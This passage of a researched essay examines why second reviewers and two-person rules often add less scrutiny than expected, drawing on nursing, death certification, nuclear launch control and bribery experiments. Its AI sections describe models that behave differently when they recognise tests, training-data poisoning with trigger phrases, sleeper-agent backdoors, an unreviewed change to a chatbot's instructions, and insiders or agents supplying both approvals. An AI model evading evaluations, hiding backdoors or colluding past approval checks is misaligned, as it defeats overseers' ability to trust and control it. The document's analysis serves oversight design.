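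Human reviewers share mistakes too, but perhaps fewer than AI reviewers do. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three language models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

Li and Hai collected 174,384 approve-or-reject votes from 28 models on tasks such as checking facts and reviewing code. Asking the same model again produced nearly the same errors, so a repeat run adds little as a second review. For openly available models from different families, they estimated correlations of about 0.58 on good cases and 0.60 on bad ones. These correlations are for hidden scores assumed to lie behind each vote. At the error rates in the release example, they correspond to a lower r, about 0.26 on good releases and 0.37 on bad ones. A second veto held by such a model would be worth about 6.9 B instead of 11.7 B.

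A model that grades another can also miss mistakes they both make. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models that were less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, because a judge marks a wrong answer as right if it would have given the same answer. Judges also underrated models that were more accurate. A developer that uses its current model to grade a stronger successor may therefore get a score that is too low overall and still miss the faults the successor has inherited.

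### Three signatures on one set of tests

A company's board, an outside auditor and a government agency may together be little better than a single check on the release of an AI model if all three rely on the developer's own evaluations.

Suppose that the developer's tests give a clean result for 15% of dangerous models, that everyone who reads a clean result approves, and that each of the three bodies also makes enough independent mistakes to bring its total rate of wrongful approval to 20%. The three bodies would then unanimously approve just over 15% of dangerous models, compared with fewer than 1% if all their errors were independent. Adding more signatures based on the same report cannot bring the rate below 15%.

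Separate tests would lower that floor, but perhaps not by much if the model behaves differently when it detects a test. An agency might write its own questions, hire its own staff and still get the same misleading result as the developer, because the model recognises both sets of questions as tests. The agency would need independent evidence that does not come from recognisable tests, such as records of how the model behaved when the company's engineers used it for ordinary work.

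### Ways to reduce shared mistakes

In a blind second review, the second reviewer gives a verdict before learning the first one's. This prevents cascades, but a second reviewer who receives only approved files can infer the first verdict, so the organisation has to send every file to both reviewers. In the release example, that means 100 second reviews instead of 87.5. Blind review also doesn't prevent shared mistakes on cases that are hard for everyone. Knight and Leveson's students worked without seeing each other's programs, and about half of the faults still involved two or more programs.

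Using a different method can help more than adding another person. In *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, Littlewood and Miller showed mathematically that developing programs with diverse methods makes them less likely to fail simultaneously. In the earlier example, half of all bad proposals were hard to spot. If a second reviewer used a method that made those easy to spot but the other half hard, the two reviewers together would catch every bad proposal.

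The difference between reviewers has to be substantial. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded from a follow-up analysis that minor differences in working environment would do little to reduce shared faults. Ron and colleagues varied the AI company and the programming language, but many pairs of programs still failed on exactly the same cases. Hossain and colleagues found that top models from different companies shared about as many errors as models from the same company.

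Reviewers who make different mistakes can also be less skilled. The top models in Hossain and colleagues' study shared few errors with a group of smaller, openly available models, but the smaller models were right only about two-thirds of the time. A vote among all eleven models was slightly less accurate than a vote among GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 alone. The loss of accuracy would be greater if every model had a veto, because the weaker ones would block many good proposals.

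An organisation can measure how often its reviewers make the same mistake by giving them cases with known answers. Li and Hai did this with half of their cases, used the results to choose how many approvals to require, and tested that choice on the other half. Compared with simple majority voting, considering how bad wrong approvals and wrong rejections are reduced the average loss by about 13%. Also considering the correlation between reviewers' errors brought the total reduction to about 16%. A company should therefore decide how much worse it is to release something bad than to block something good before it measures correlation.

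Measurement is much harder when the errors that matter are rare. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) found clear evidence that using diverse programs improves reliability, but no agreement on how much. They considered the reliability of any particular system difficult to establish. To be 95% confident that two reviewers would jointly approve fewer than one dangerous model in 1,000, a company would have to show them about 3,000 models known to be dangerous and see no joint approvals.

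## Why a second signature often adds no scrutiny

A reviewer's error rate depends on how carefully they check, and adding a second signature gives both reviewers a reason to check less carefully. The break-even formula leaves out this effect because it treats each reviewer's error rate as fixed.

### Relying on the other reviewer

When two people review a file, a reviewer who finds a fault prevents a wrongful approval only if the other would have missed it. If the other catches 80% of faults, the first reviewer's work can affect the outcome in only one faulty file in five, whereas a lone reviewer's work can affect it in every faulty file.

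Suppose each half hour of checking halves the chance of missing a fault. A lone reviewer stops after about 70 minutes, when she misses 20% of faults and further checking is no longer worth her time. If a second reviewer with equal skill and an equal stake in the result joins her, each may stop after about 35 minutes and miss 45%. Since 0.45² is about 0.20, the pair approves about as many faulty files as she did alone.

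Let V be the expected harm to a reviewer from a file that nobody checks, m the share of faults she misses, and n the share her colleague misses. If their errors are independent, the expected harm is V·m·n. The time she spends is worth k·ln(1/m) to her, where k reflects how much she values her time. The sum of the two is smallest when m·n = k/V. A lone reviewer, for whom n is 1, misses 20% of faults, so k/V is 20%. With a colleague, the share they both miss, m·n, is still 20%, however they split the work. One of them may even do the full 70 minutes while the other signs without reading.

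The exact tie depends on the assumption about time. If the last faults are much harder to find than the first, two people who each do the easier part of the work can do better than one. For example, if the time needed for a further small reduction in m rises with 1/m² instead of 1/m, each reviewer misses 34% and the pair misses 12%. That is better than the lone reviewer's 20%, but much worse than the 4% the pair would miss if both worked as hard as a lone reviewer.

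Two reviewers can also do worse than one if they overestimate each other. In the original example, a reviewer who believes her colleague misses only 20% of faults has no reason to check, so if both believe this, neither reads the file before signing.

An organisation can restore the 4% by holding each reviewer responsible for every fault they miss, even if the other reviewer catches it. To do this, it has to find out what each reviewer missed, which ordinary records seldom include.

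Scott Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, applied similar reasoning to calls for more guards at US nuclear facilities after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Guards may shirk because they expect others to act. An extra guard may be a disloyal insider who endangers the whole site. Managers who feel safer may take more risks, just as an official might propose a doubtful project because someone else will review it. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated adding guards to a simple security system, and the results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses. Sagan acknowledged that his arguments were a reason to think carefully about the number of guards. They do not show that adding guards would fail to improve security.

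### Deferring to the person who knows more

A reviewer may also approve because she doesn't know enough to refuse. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In their model, a subordinate studies several possible projects and recommends one to a superior, who can overrule him. At least one project would be very bad for her, and without information she can't tell which. If she has learned nothing herself, she does best to accept his recommendation, provided their aims are not too far apart. He then has real authority, although she keeps the formal right to refuse.

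The superior can choose how much to learn about the projects. Suppose she would gain B from the project she would choose if fully informed, the subordinate is informed with probability e, and his favourite project gives her a share α of B on average. Being informed herself then raises her expected gain by (1 − αe)B, and she studies the projects until the effort of learning more outweighs the expected benefit. If he is informed 80% of the time and his favourite gives her 90% of B on average, being informed gains her 0.28B, compared with B if he learns nothing. She therefore checks least when the subordinate is diligent and shares her aims.

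Signing without checking can be a sensible use of a superior's time. Aghion and Tirole also show that a subordinate has less reason to investigate when his superior interferes more, so she may gain by leaving him alone. But signing without checking is dangerous if she misjudges his honesty or competence.

Reviewers are more likely to defer when they are short of time. Aghion and Tirole mention company directors and external thesis examiners, who usually have to accept the annual report or thesis if they get involved only once it is finished. A company safety committee is in much the same position if it first sees the test results just before a release.

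An uninformed superior still has some power if the subordinate can prove what he says. In a variant of the model, one of the possible projects would harm her, and she approves a proposal only after seeing evidence that it isn't that project. A second signatory who can't judge a proposal without help can likewise refuse to sign until someone produces specific, verifiable evidence.

### Nurses who check each other's medicines

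Many hospitals require two nurses to check a medicine before a patient receives it. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, 2019) found 13 studies of this practice, only three of good quality. One of the three linked double-checking to fewer errors, one found no link, and the third reported only how often nurses followed the rule. None of the 13 measured whether double-checking reduced harm to patients.

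In 2016, observers at a children's hospital in Sydney followed 298 nurses as they gave 5,140 doses. The hospital required an independent double-check for 3,563 of these, in which neither nurse was to tell the other what she should find. Nurses completed some form of double-check for 93% of them, but only 36 checks were independent. In nearly all the others, one nurse gave the other information that could influence her. The error rate was 72 per 100 doses with a double-check and 71 per 100 without one. (Errors included departures from hospital procedure, which is partly why the rates are so high.)

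These numbers do not prove that the checks were useless. Only 231 doses lacked a complete double-check, so the comparison is imprecise. After adjustment for differences between patients, nurses and working conditions, the results were consistent with anything from a 35% reduction in the odds of an error to a 21% increase. Only 36 checks were independent, too few to judge their effect.

Nurses at the same hospital also double-checked 416 of the 1,577 doses for which the rule did not require it. Across the 1,577 doses, the error rate was 29 per 100 with a double-check and 37 per 100 without. Less experienced nurses were more likely to ask for these checks, perhaps because they were unsure. A colleague who is asked a real question may look more closely. Nurses who ask for help may also be more careful in other ways.

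A later trial, published in March 2026, tested independent checks directly. Eighty-two nurses from two children's hospitals prepared simulated doses containing planted errors, sometimes alone and sometimes in pairs. Single checkers caught 66% of the errors and pairs caught 78%. Pairs would have caught about 89% if each nurse had done as well as a single checker and their errors had been independent. The pairs did only as well as two independent checkers who each missed 47% of errors, compared with the 34% that single checkers missed.

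Mistakes that both nurses would make can explain part of that gap, but the trial also found direct evidence that nurses relied on the other checker. Nurses with less than five years' experience detected 26% more errors when checking alone than when they were the first of two checkers. Double-checking brought no significant improvement for this group, while experienced nurses improved from 63% to 83%.

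Second checks also fail for reasons other than reliance. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of an available second nurse, and notes that junior nurses may hesitate to question a senior colleague. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* describes 29 errors that a double-check could still have stopped, all of which reached the simulated patient. In 14 of these cases, the nurses had gone over the incorrect step together and still missed the mistake.

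Even a double-check that works may take too much time to be worthwhile for routine medicines. *Oncology nurses’ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites an older study that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines under double-checking and 2.98 under single-checking, or one error prevented for about every 1,160 double-checks. At the 6.4 minutes per check measured in Sydney, preventing one error would take about 124 hours of a second nurse's time. That could be justified for a drug that kills at the wrong dose, but hardly for a vitamin tablet. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, a US patient-safety organisation, similarly defends the selective use of independent checks in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them*.

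### Certificates signed on trust

Harold Shipman, a family doctor in the north of England, killed at least 215 of his patients over 24 years. Before a cremation, a second doctor had to confirm the cause of death that the first had certified. The Shipman Inquiry's *Third Report* (2003) explains why this check never exposed him.

The founders of the system wanted the second doctor to hold a prestigious public post and to investigate each death personally. By Shipman's time, the first doctor usually chose the second, who was often a colleague or friend. Shipman would visit a colleague's surgery and give a full and persuasive account of the patient's illness. The colleague then looked at the body, usually briefly, and signed without seeing the medical records and in most cases without questioning anyone else. Even a careful examination of the body would have revealed nothing suspicious. Shipman's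 account was therefore the only important evidence for both certificates.

Doctors also had reasons not to request the records. Doing so could seem to question a friend's honesty, and the Shipman Inquiry noted that if a doctor studied them closely, the next certificate might go to someone less conscientious. Most of the doctors who gave evidence had never thought they were supposed to consider whether a colleague was hiding wrongdoing. A third doctor, the crematorium's medical referee, had to authorise the cremation but did so mainly from the forms.

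Some crematoria required the second doctor to question at least one other person, such as a relative or a nurse. Doctors nearly always complied, and those the Shipman Inquiry asked reported no hostility or distress among the relatives they approached. The crematorium Shipman's colleagues dealt with had no such rule. The Inquiry concluded that questioning relatives would probably have led to his detection at some stage, because they could have contradicted his lies about the deaths, and it thought the prospect of such questioning would have deterred him. Nobody can test that conclusion, but it is plausible because relatives had evidence that Shipman did not control.

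The second certificate was still in use in 2019, as the amended *Guidance to crematorium medical referees* (2018) shows. England and Wales suspended it during the Covid-19 pandemic and later abolished it. Since September 2024, a medical examiner who did not treat the patient has had to review every death that a coroner does not investigate. The examiner considers the medical records and gives the family a chance to raise concerns.

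A second signature can also fail to add scrutiny without anyone lying. Under Britain's Abortion Act 1967, two doctors must normally certify that a woman has legal grounds for an abortion. In 2012, the Care Quality Commission (CQC), which regulates health care in England, inspected abortion providers and found clear evidence at 14 locations that doctors had signed forms in advance. The other doctor could then decide alone. Andrew Lansley, then Health Secretary, told Parliament that the grounds must relate to a specific woman, which a doctor cannot certify before knowing who she is.

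The CQC found no evidence that any woman had received poor care at the 14 locations. The second opinion may therefore have been unnecessary, though the inspectors could have missed other problems because they spent less than two weeks looking specifically for pre-signed forms. The CQC abandoned 580 other inspections of hospitals and care homes to carry out these ones, according to HuffPost's *14 NHS Trusts 'Pre-Signed' Abortion Documents, CQC Inspection Finds*.

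### Two people checking a machine

Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act covers remote biometric identification, such as a camera system that compares passers-by with a list of wanted people. The organisation using the system may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

The two-person requirement does not cover systems that only confirm a person's claimed identity, such as those at passport gates. EU or national lawmakers can also waive it for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. A false match in these areas may lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry. The requirement was due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed it to 2 December 2027.

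Separate verification will help little if both people defer to the machine. In 2000, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and colleagues used a flight simulation to compare people working alone with two-person crews. Crews were just as likely as individuals to follow a wrong automated instruction that other instruments contradicted, and to miss an event that the automation had failed to report.

Deference can also affect trained specialists. In a study published in 2012, Itiel Dror and colleagues gave 23 fingerprint examiners computer-generated lists of possible matches and secretly changed the position of the correct print. Examiners more often missed the correct print when it was low on the list, and they made more false identifications near the top. An organisation could reduce this effect by hiding the system's ranking and showing each verifier the suggested match among several similar faces.

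The preamble to the AI Act allows one of the two verifiers to be the system's operator, and suggests that automatically recording the separate verifications in the system's logs could be enough. Such a record proves that two people confirmed the match, but not that either compared the faces. Zhao and colleagues make the same point about nurses' records of double-checks.

### What a low refusal rate proves

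Critics often call a reviewer a rubber stamp because it almost never refuses. The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which approves secret surveillance for national security, refused 11 of more than 33,900 applications between 1979 and 2012, or about three in 10,000.

The court changed many more applications than it refused. In 2013 its presiding judge, Reggie Walton, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that 24.4% of applications over three months had changed substantively because of the court's questions or actions. He added that the government altered or withheld others before final submission, often after learning that a judge would not approve them. In 2017, the court refused 26 of 1,614 applications completely and 50 in part, and modified another 391.

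Consultations under the Endangered Species Act have a similarly low refusal rate. In a 2015 study, Jacob Malcom and Ya-Wei Li of the conservation group Defenders of Wildlife examined 88,290 consultations by the US Fish and Wildlife Service from January 2008 to April 2015. Only two of the 6,829 formal consultations, again about three in 10,000, ended with a finding that the project would jeopardise a species. No project was stopped or extensively altered because of such a finding.

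Malcom and Li used these figures to rebut complaints that the law blocks development. The figures are less useful for judging whether the Service protects species, because officials may have persuaded agencies to move a road or reduce a dam's effects before the formal finding, or may have approved projects they should have opposed. The court's data on modifications provide at least some evidence of activity between application and approval, which a count of final findings cannot.

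The refusal rate can't show whether a reviewer is scrutinizing applications, because strict and careless reviews can produce the same rate. Suppose 1,000 applicants each have a project, and 200 of the projects are seriously flawed. If the applicants expect a strict review, they may repair 190 of the flawed projects before applying, and the reviewer then refuses the remaining ten. If they expect a careless review, they submit all 200 unrepaired, and the reviewer refuses ten and approves 190. The refusal rate is 1% in both cases.

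A high refusal rate does not prove scrutiny either. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the US health insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 payment requests in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is too little time to study a medical file, even if the refusals were correct. Cigna disputed the report and said the process helped to speed up payments for routine care.

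### Tests for rubber-stamping

The most direct way to test a review is to submit faulty cases and see whether the reviewer approves them. In 2007, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, reported that its investigators had invented a company, applied to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for a licence to buy radioactive material, and received it within 28 days. The investigators also applied to a state regulator, but withdrew when its staff said that they would visit the company's office first. The planned visit stopped the fake application, but the state's statistics would not count it as a refusal.

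Planted cases can also measure how much each member of a pair relies on the other. Suppose a manager wants to know whether a reviewer still misses 20% of faults or has slipped to 45%. If the manager plants 30 faulty files and treats ten or more approvals as a sign of slipping, the test will be right about 93% of the time, whichever rate is true. The manager should also plant some sound files, because a reviewer who refused everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

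Reviewers must not be able to recognise the planted files, or they will make a special effort with them. This limits what an announced exercise can prove. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a typical hospital staff member identified or avoided six of the eight hazards planted in a simulation. But the median participant performed only one of the seven double-check steps, so good results on the hazards did not mean that the second check was working.

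When cases are too dangerous or complicated to fake, an organisation can ask a new reviewer to examine a sample of old files without knowing the original verdicts. To measure deference, it can randomly divide new files into two groups and show the second reviewer the first reviewer's approval in only one. If she finds fewer problems in the group where she sees the approval, she is probably deferring to her colleague.

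A re-review is most informative when it checks the original evidence. In March 2020, the US Justice Department's Inspector General compared the facts in a sample of 29 approved surveillance applications with the FBI's supporting files. The FBI could not find files for four of them. The other 25 all contained apparent errors or unsupported statements, about 20 each on average. The Justice Department later told the court that only two errors in the sample were material and that neither invalidated an approval. Even so, the audit showed that judges could question and modify applications without discovering factual errors.

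Changes made before approval are easier to count, but an organisation has to distinguish those that reduce a risk from corrections to wording. It should also ask who prompted the changes. It can do both if it keeps the first draft, the reviewer's questions and the final version. These records would also show some of the repairs that a refusal rate leaves out, but not the projects that applicants never proposed.

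Time per file is even easier to record. It can reveal that a reviewer approved a 200-page report in three minutes, but a long review time may only mean that the file sat open on a screen. In Sydney, the second nurse spent an average of 6.4 minutes on each check, although almost none of the checks were independent.

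## Two-person control against a disloyal or reckless insider

US nuclear forces have developed two-person control in unusual detail, and their public manuals describe much of it.

### How US nuclear forces divide access

The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020) calls this arrangement the two-person concept. With few exceptions, nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon or certain critical parts of one. Both people must know the safety rules for the task, and each must be able to detect promptly when the other does something incorrect or unauthorised. Whoever notices such an act must move at once to stop it. The official who controls entry to the area does not count as one of the two people inside.

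Staff must report a violation whenever a lone person had the opportunity to tamper with a weapon, even if nobody thinks the person did. Inspectors can therefore check compliance without knowing anyone's intentions, which is much easier than finding out whether a reviewer read a file.

The Air Force also restricts who can work together. Two people with only interim certification may not form a team, and some people with specialised knowledge of the weapons' vulnerabilities may not join a team with access to those weapons. Both team members must also have passed the screening set out in the U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP)* (2024). According to ClearanceJobs' *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) Explained* (2025), an official interviews each candidate and reviews their security investigation, personnel file and health records. Candidates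 are subject to drug tests, and those in some command posts can face random polygraph examinations. Supervisors continue to observe the behaviour of certified personnel.

Physical barriers back up these rules. President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule* gives the example of two launch keys placed too far apart for one person to turn both in the short time allowed. U.S. Air Force doctrine describes coded locks, called permissive action links, which prevent anyone from arming or firing a weapon without an authorised code. Two guards who conspired to steal such a weapon would still lack the code needed to use it.

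Under the U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile System* (2023), two officers staff each launch centre, and both must authenticate an order before they send a launch command. No individual or code team may hold all the information needed to launch. Crews also check other crews, because in normal operation at least two launch centres must be able to monitor each missile and block its launch. If only one centre sends a launch command, a timer delays it for at least 30 minutes so that another centre can notice and cancel it.

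The other centres can therefore veto a lone crew's launch by objecting, but the launch goes ahead if they stay silent. The Air Force probably accepts this because an enemy attack might have destroyed the other centres, and requiring their concurrence would then stop the last surviving crew from carrying out a genuine order. In peacetime, if only one centre can still control the missiles, it must give up its launch codes and keep only the code that blocks a launch. If the Air Force needs that centre to be able to launch, it puts a second crew in the same room, and both crews must authenticate the order.

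In an emergency, staff may depart from many of the safety rules, but they may never launch without a valid, authenticated order. These controls apply to the people who carry out a launch order, not to the president, who alone can give it.

The controls also depend on people following them. One officer in a launch centre may sleep on duty only while the blast door is secured. The Associated Press reported in 2013 that officers had twice that year left the door open while a crewmate slept. In 2014, the Air Force implicated about 90 launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in cheating on proficiency tests, either by sharing answers or by failing to report colleagues who did. These officers had passed the reliability screening, yet many covered for each other, although cheating on a test is much less serious than helping with an unauthorised launch.

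### The submarine B-59

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, US destroyers dropped practice depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to surface, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. In the popular version, Vasily Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine brigade, prevented a nuclear war by vetoing the torpedo's use. National Geographic (2016) describes a rule that the captain needed the consent of all three senior officers on board, but warns that the details are controversial. Peace News treats this requirement as established.

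The evidence for a formal veto is thin. Vadim Orlov, who led the radio-intercept team on B-59, recalls in the National Security Archive's *Recollections of Vadim Orlov (USSR Submarine B-59)* that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, had lost contact with Moscow and that men were fainting in the heat. Savitsky ordered an officer to prepare the nuclear torpedo, but decided to surface after consulting Arkhipov and the political officer, Ivan Maslennikov. Orlov describes no vote. According to a 2002 press report, the Lawrence Journal-World's *Papers*, Arkhipov told Savitsky that the condition for firing, a ruptured hull, had not been met. Arms Control Wonk (2010) does describe a vote, but says the three officers had agreed among themselves to hold one if they could not reach Moscow.

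Another account puts the crisis after B-59 had surfaced. Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another submarine in the brigade, told an interviewer in 2012 that Savitsky had thought he was under attack and called for a dive and for the nuclear torpedo. In Ketov's account, a signalling officer blocking the stairway kept Savitsky from getting below quickly, and Arkhipov, who saw that the Americans were only signalling, called Savitsky back and calmed him down. The National Security Archive (2022), which reports this interview, notes that Ketov did not witness the exchange. Arkhipov did, but he avoided the subject in his only known public statement. *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations* describes searchlights and gunfire that left the captain unable to understand what was happening, but no order to prepare a nuclear weapon and no intervention by Arkhipov.

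The other submarine commanders did not believe that Savitsky would have given the order, according to *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Burr and Blanton, 2002). The paper also describes an incident on another submarine, B-130, whose captain ordered his crew to prepare the torpedoes, including the nuclear one. The officer responsible for the nuclear torpedo's security warned him that nobody could arm it without permission from headquarters.

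The B-59 incident is therefore weak evidence about whether a formal veto works. If Orlov or Ketov is right, it suggests that an excited commander may listen to a colleague of equal rank, especially one who has noticed something he missed. A frightened junior officer with a formal veto might have achieved less.

### What collusion does to the odds

Suppose one person in 1,000 would misuse access to something dangerous. If the misuse takes two people, and their loyalties are independent, both would be willing in only one pair in a million. But a disloyal insider might recruit or coerce a loyal colleague. If he succeeds one time in 20, the risk is 1/1,000 × 1/20, or one in 20,000. That is 50 times the risk for independent pairs, but a twentieth of the risk from one person acting alone. If either member of the pair could recruit the other, the risk is about one in 10,000.

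Nearly all the remaining risk comes from recruitment. Screening that halved the number of disloyal people would halve this risk, as would halving the chance that recruitment succeeds.

Rotating partners, which NIST suggests as a defence against collusion, can make collusion harder or easier. It helps prevent collusion if recruiting someone takes months of friendship, because partners then change too soon. But it gives an insider more chances to find an accomplice if he can safely approach each new partner. If each colleague has a 5% chance of agreeing, an insider with one fixed partner has a 5% chance of finding an accomplice, while one who works with 20 colleagues in turn has a 64% chance.

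Two-person control also works better when colleagues report suspicious approaches. If 5% of the people an insider approaches agree to help, half report him and the rest say nothing, he has about a 9% chance of finding an accomplice before someone reports him. If only one in ten reports him, his chance is about a third. An organisation that rotates its staff therefore needs an easy and safe way for them to report a colleague.

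Random pairing makes an accomplice less useful to an insider. If a computer picks the insider's partner from 20 colleagues just before each shift, he will work with his accomplice on about one shift in 20. He may still get a dozen opportunities a year, which is enough for a patient thief, but he can't count on getting one on any particular day.

Separate chains of command make coercion harder. If the second person works for the first and would give in to pressure half of the time, the risk rises from one in 20,000 to one in 2,000. Two people of equal rank who report to the same director may be no better protected against that director, since both may assume that an order from above is authorised. If they work in different departments, a disloyal director can give orders to only one of them.

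An insider may also deceive a colleague instead of recruiting one. A 2014 National Security Agency memo alleged that Edward Snowden, who leaked the agency's secret files, had asked a colleague to type a password at Snowden's terminal and then captured it. Snowden has denied stealing passwords. If a computer accepts a password as proof of a second person's approval, an insider who obtains a colleague's password can supply both approvals.

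### Experiments with bribery

One in 20 may be far too optimistic when both people stand to profit. Businesses and public administrations often call two-person rules the four-eyes principle, and many use them against corruption. Jan Theodor Schikora tested the principle in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (2011), with a game in which participants could exchange bribes for favours. Corrupt behaviour became more common when two people had to decide together.

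Ori Weisel and Shaul Shalvi found a similar willingness to cheat together in *The Collaborative Roots of Corruption* (2015). One participant rolled a die in private and reported the number. A partner saw the report, then privately rolled a die and reported that number. Both earned money if the numbers matched. Honest pairs would have matched about 17% of the time, but these pairs reported a match about 82% of the time. Pairs cheated less when one partner had less to gain from a match, or nothing.

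Anna Bodenschatz and Bernd Irlenbusch's *Do Two Bribe Less Than One?* (2019) is one of the few experiments to test the four-eyes principle directly. Laboratory participants play for small sums and do not risk prison or their careers, so an employer can't infer from their behaviour how often its own staff would collude. Their behaviour does give a reason to choose a second person who gains nothing from the act. For example, a trader and a controller on a fixed salary are a better pair to approve a risky trade than two traders who share a bonus.

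### Two people in the cockpit

On 24 March 2015, Andreas Lubitz, the co-pilot of Germanwings Flight 9525, locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew the aircraft into the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. The captain could not get back in because the cockpit door was reinforced to keep out hijackers. Three days after the crash, the European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA, recommended that airlines keep at least two authorised people in the cockpit at all times. A flight attendant could stand in when one pilot left.

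A flight attendant would not meet the Air Force's standard for a second person, because most attendants can't tell whether a pilot has selected the wrong altitude. But an attendant could have opened the door for the captain, which might have been enough. The rule also created risks. Crews had to keep the door open longer while people changed places, and many more employees, any of whom might have been the disloyal insider, gained access to a cockpit with only one pilot in it.

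EASA relaxed its recommendation in 2016 and told airlines to assess the risks themselves. Airlines were to consider how they screened and supported their pilots, and the dangers of opening the cockpit door and having an extra person inside. Lufthansa and other German airlines dropped the rule in 2017.

European regulators then focused more on pilots' mental health. Rules adopted in 2018 require airlines to assess pilots psychologically before hiring them and to give them access to a support programme. French investigators had found that Lubitz hid his illness from his employer and that doctors who knew about it did not alert the authorities. Deliberate crashes are so rare that accident figures are unlikely to show whether the change made passengers safer.

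### Model weights, training and secret instructions

An insider at an AI company could copy a model's weights, tamper with its training or give it secret instructions. Of these threats, copying the weights is most like gaining unauthorised access to a nuclear weapon, because a second person can easily recognise it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, recommends keeping all copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems, giving fewer people access and running an insider-threat programme.

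Shortening the access list can reduce the risk of theft as much as requiring a second person's approval. If 1,000 employees can each copy the weights alone, and one in 1,000 would do so, the company should expect one theft. A two-person rule lowers the expected number to 0.05 if an insider can recruit a colleague one time in 20. Cutting the list to 50 people, each still able to act alone, also lowers it to 0.05. Both measures together lower it to 0.0025, or about one chance in 400.

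Some AI developers say they require more than one approval for access to model weights. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that several parties had to approve access to the storage holding its research models' weights. Anthropic listed two-party authorisation for access to weights among the protections it introduced with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. However, it said the security standard behind these protections was not meant to stop sophisticated insiders, such as people who already had lasting access to the systems that process the weights.

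These descriptions come from the companies themselves and do not establish whether one administrator could bypass the rule. An administrator who can create accounts or edit the list of approvers can supply both approvals. The Air Force avoids a similar weakness by dividing its launch codes, and a company could address this one by requiring two people for changes to the approval system.

Tampering with training is harder for a second person to recognise. In 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that 250 malicious documents were enough to make language models with up to 13 billion parameters produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. Nobody could find those documents by reading through a training set of many millions. Later tests may not reveal the problem either. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues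 trained models to write secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws if it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour.

A second person can more easily check whether the data and code match what the company authorised. Before certain missile tests, one U.S. Air Force team inspects a silo that another team prepared. Similarly, an AI company could ask someone outside the training team to compare the files used with an approved list and find out who added any that differ. This would catch unauthorised additions, but not a harmful file on the approved list.

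Instructions to a finished model are much shorter, so a colleague can read them in full. The difficulty is making sure that nobody can skip the review. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI said that someone had changed Grok's instructions without authorisation and circumvented its review process. It promised new checks to prevent employees from changing the instructions without review, and said it would publish the instructions.

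*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, considers what insiders might do with a powerful model inside the company. People who seize power have traditionally needed soldiers, officials and other staff, any of whom could refuse. If AI systems could do this work, a few people might no longer need anyone else's cooperation. They might have sole access to the most capable models, or secretly train models to be loyal to them. The paper therefore recommends that several people authorise powerful internal uses, so that someone could again refuse.

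The insider may be the chief executive, so an approver whom the chief executive can dismiss offers little protection. At least one approver would need to answer to someone else. A company also can't require two signatures every time an engineer uses a model, because approvers would soon stop reading the requests. It could require two signatures only for uses such as removing a model's safeguards or assigning it an exceptional amount of computing power, and log other uses in records that no single user can alter.

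AI agents make it harder to count how many people have agreed to a request. If an engineer asks for access and an agent under the engineer's control approves it, only one person has agreed. Two agents running on the same model are not a safe pair either, because a hidden instruction or a flaw in training could affect both. The chance that both would misuse their access could then be close to one in 1,000, the same as for either alone.

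## Giving the veto to a body with different interests

Colleagues who share training, an employer or a bonus tend to make the same mistakes and rely on each other's checks, and they sometimes collude. A body that would be harmed by a bad approval has its own reason to look for faults, even if it knows less than a second expert.

James Madison defended the separation of powers on these grounds in *Federalist No. 51*, one of the 1787–88 essays urging Americans to ratify the Constitution. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition," he wrote. He wanted each branch of government to have the legal means to resist the others, and its members to have personal reasons to use them. A senator who wants the Senate to matter will then oppose a president who tries to bypass it, even if the senator is no wiser or more honest than the president. Madison also wanted each branch to have as little say as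 possible in appointing members of the others, and no control over their pay. He made an exception for appointing judges, because permanent tenure soon frees them from the people who chose them.

### How divided control limits what officials can take

Persson, Roland and Tabellini modeled this idea formally in *Separation of Powers and Political Accountability* (1997). In their model, dividing power protects voters if the executive and the legislature want different things and neither can set policy without the other's agreement. A simplified version with invented numbers shows why both conditions matter.

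Suppose a country can raise at most £100 million a year in taxes, and voters want public services costing £40 million. Officials care mainly about the money they can divert to themselves, and they value next year's money at 80% of this year's. Voters can punish them only by removing them at the next election.

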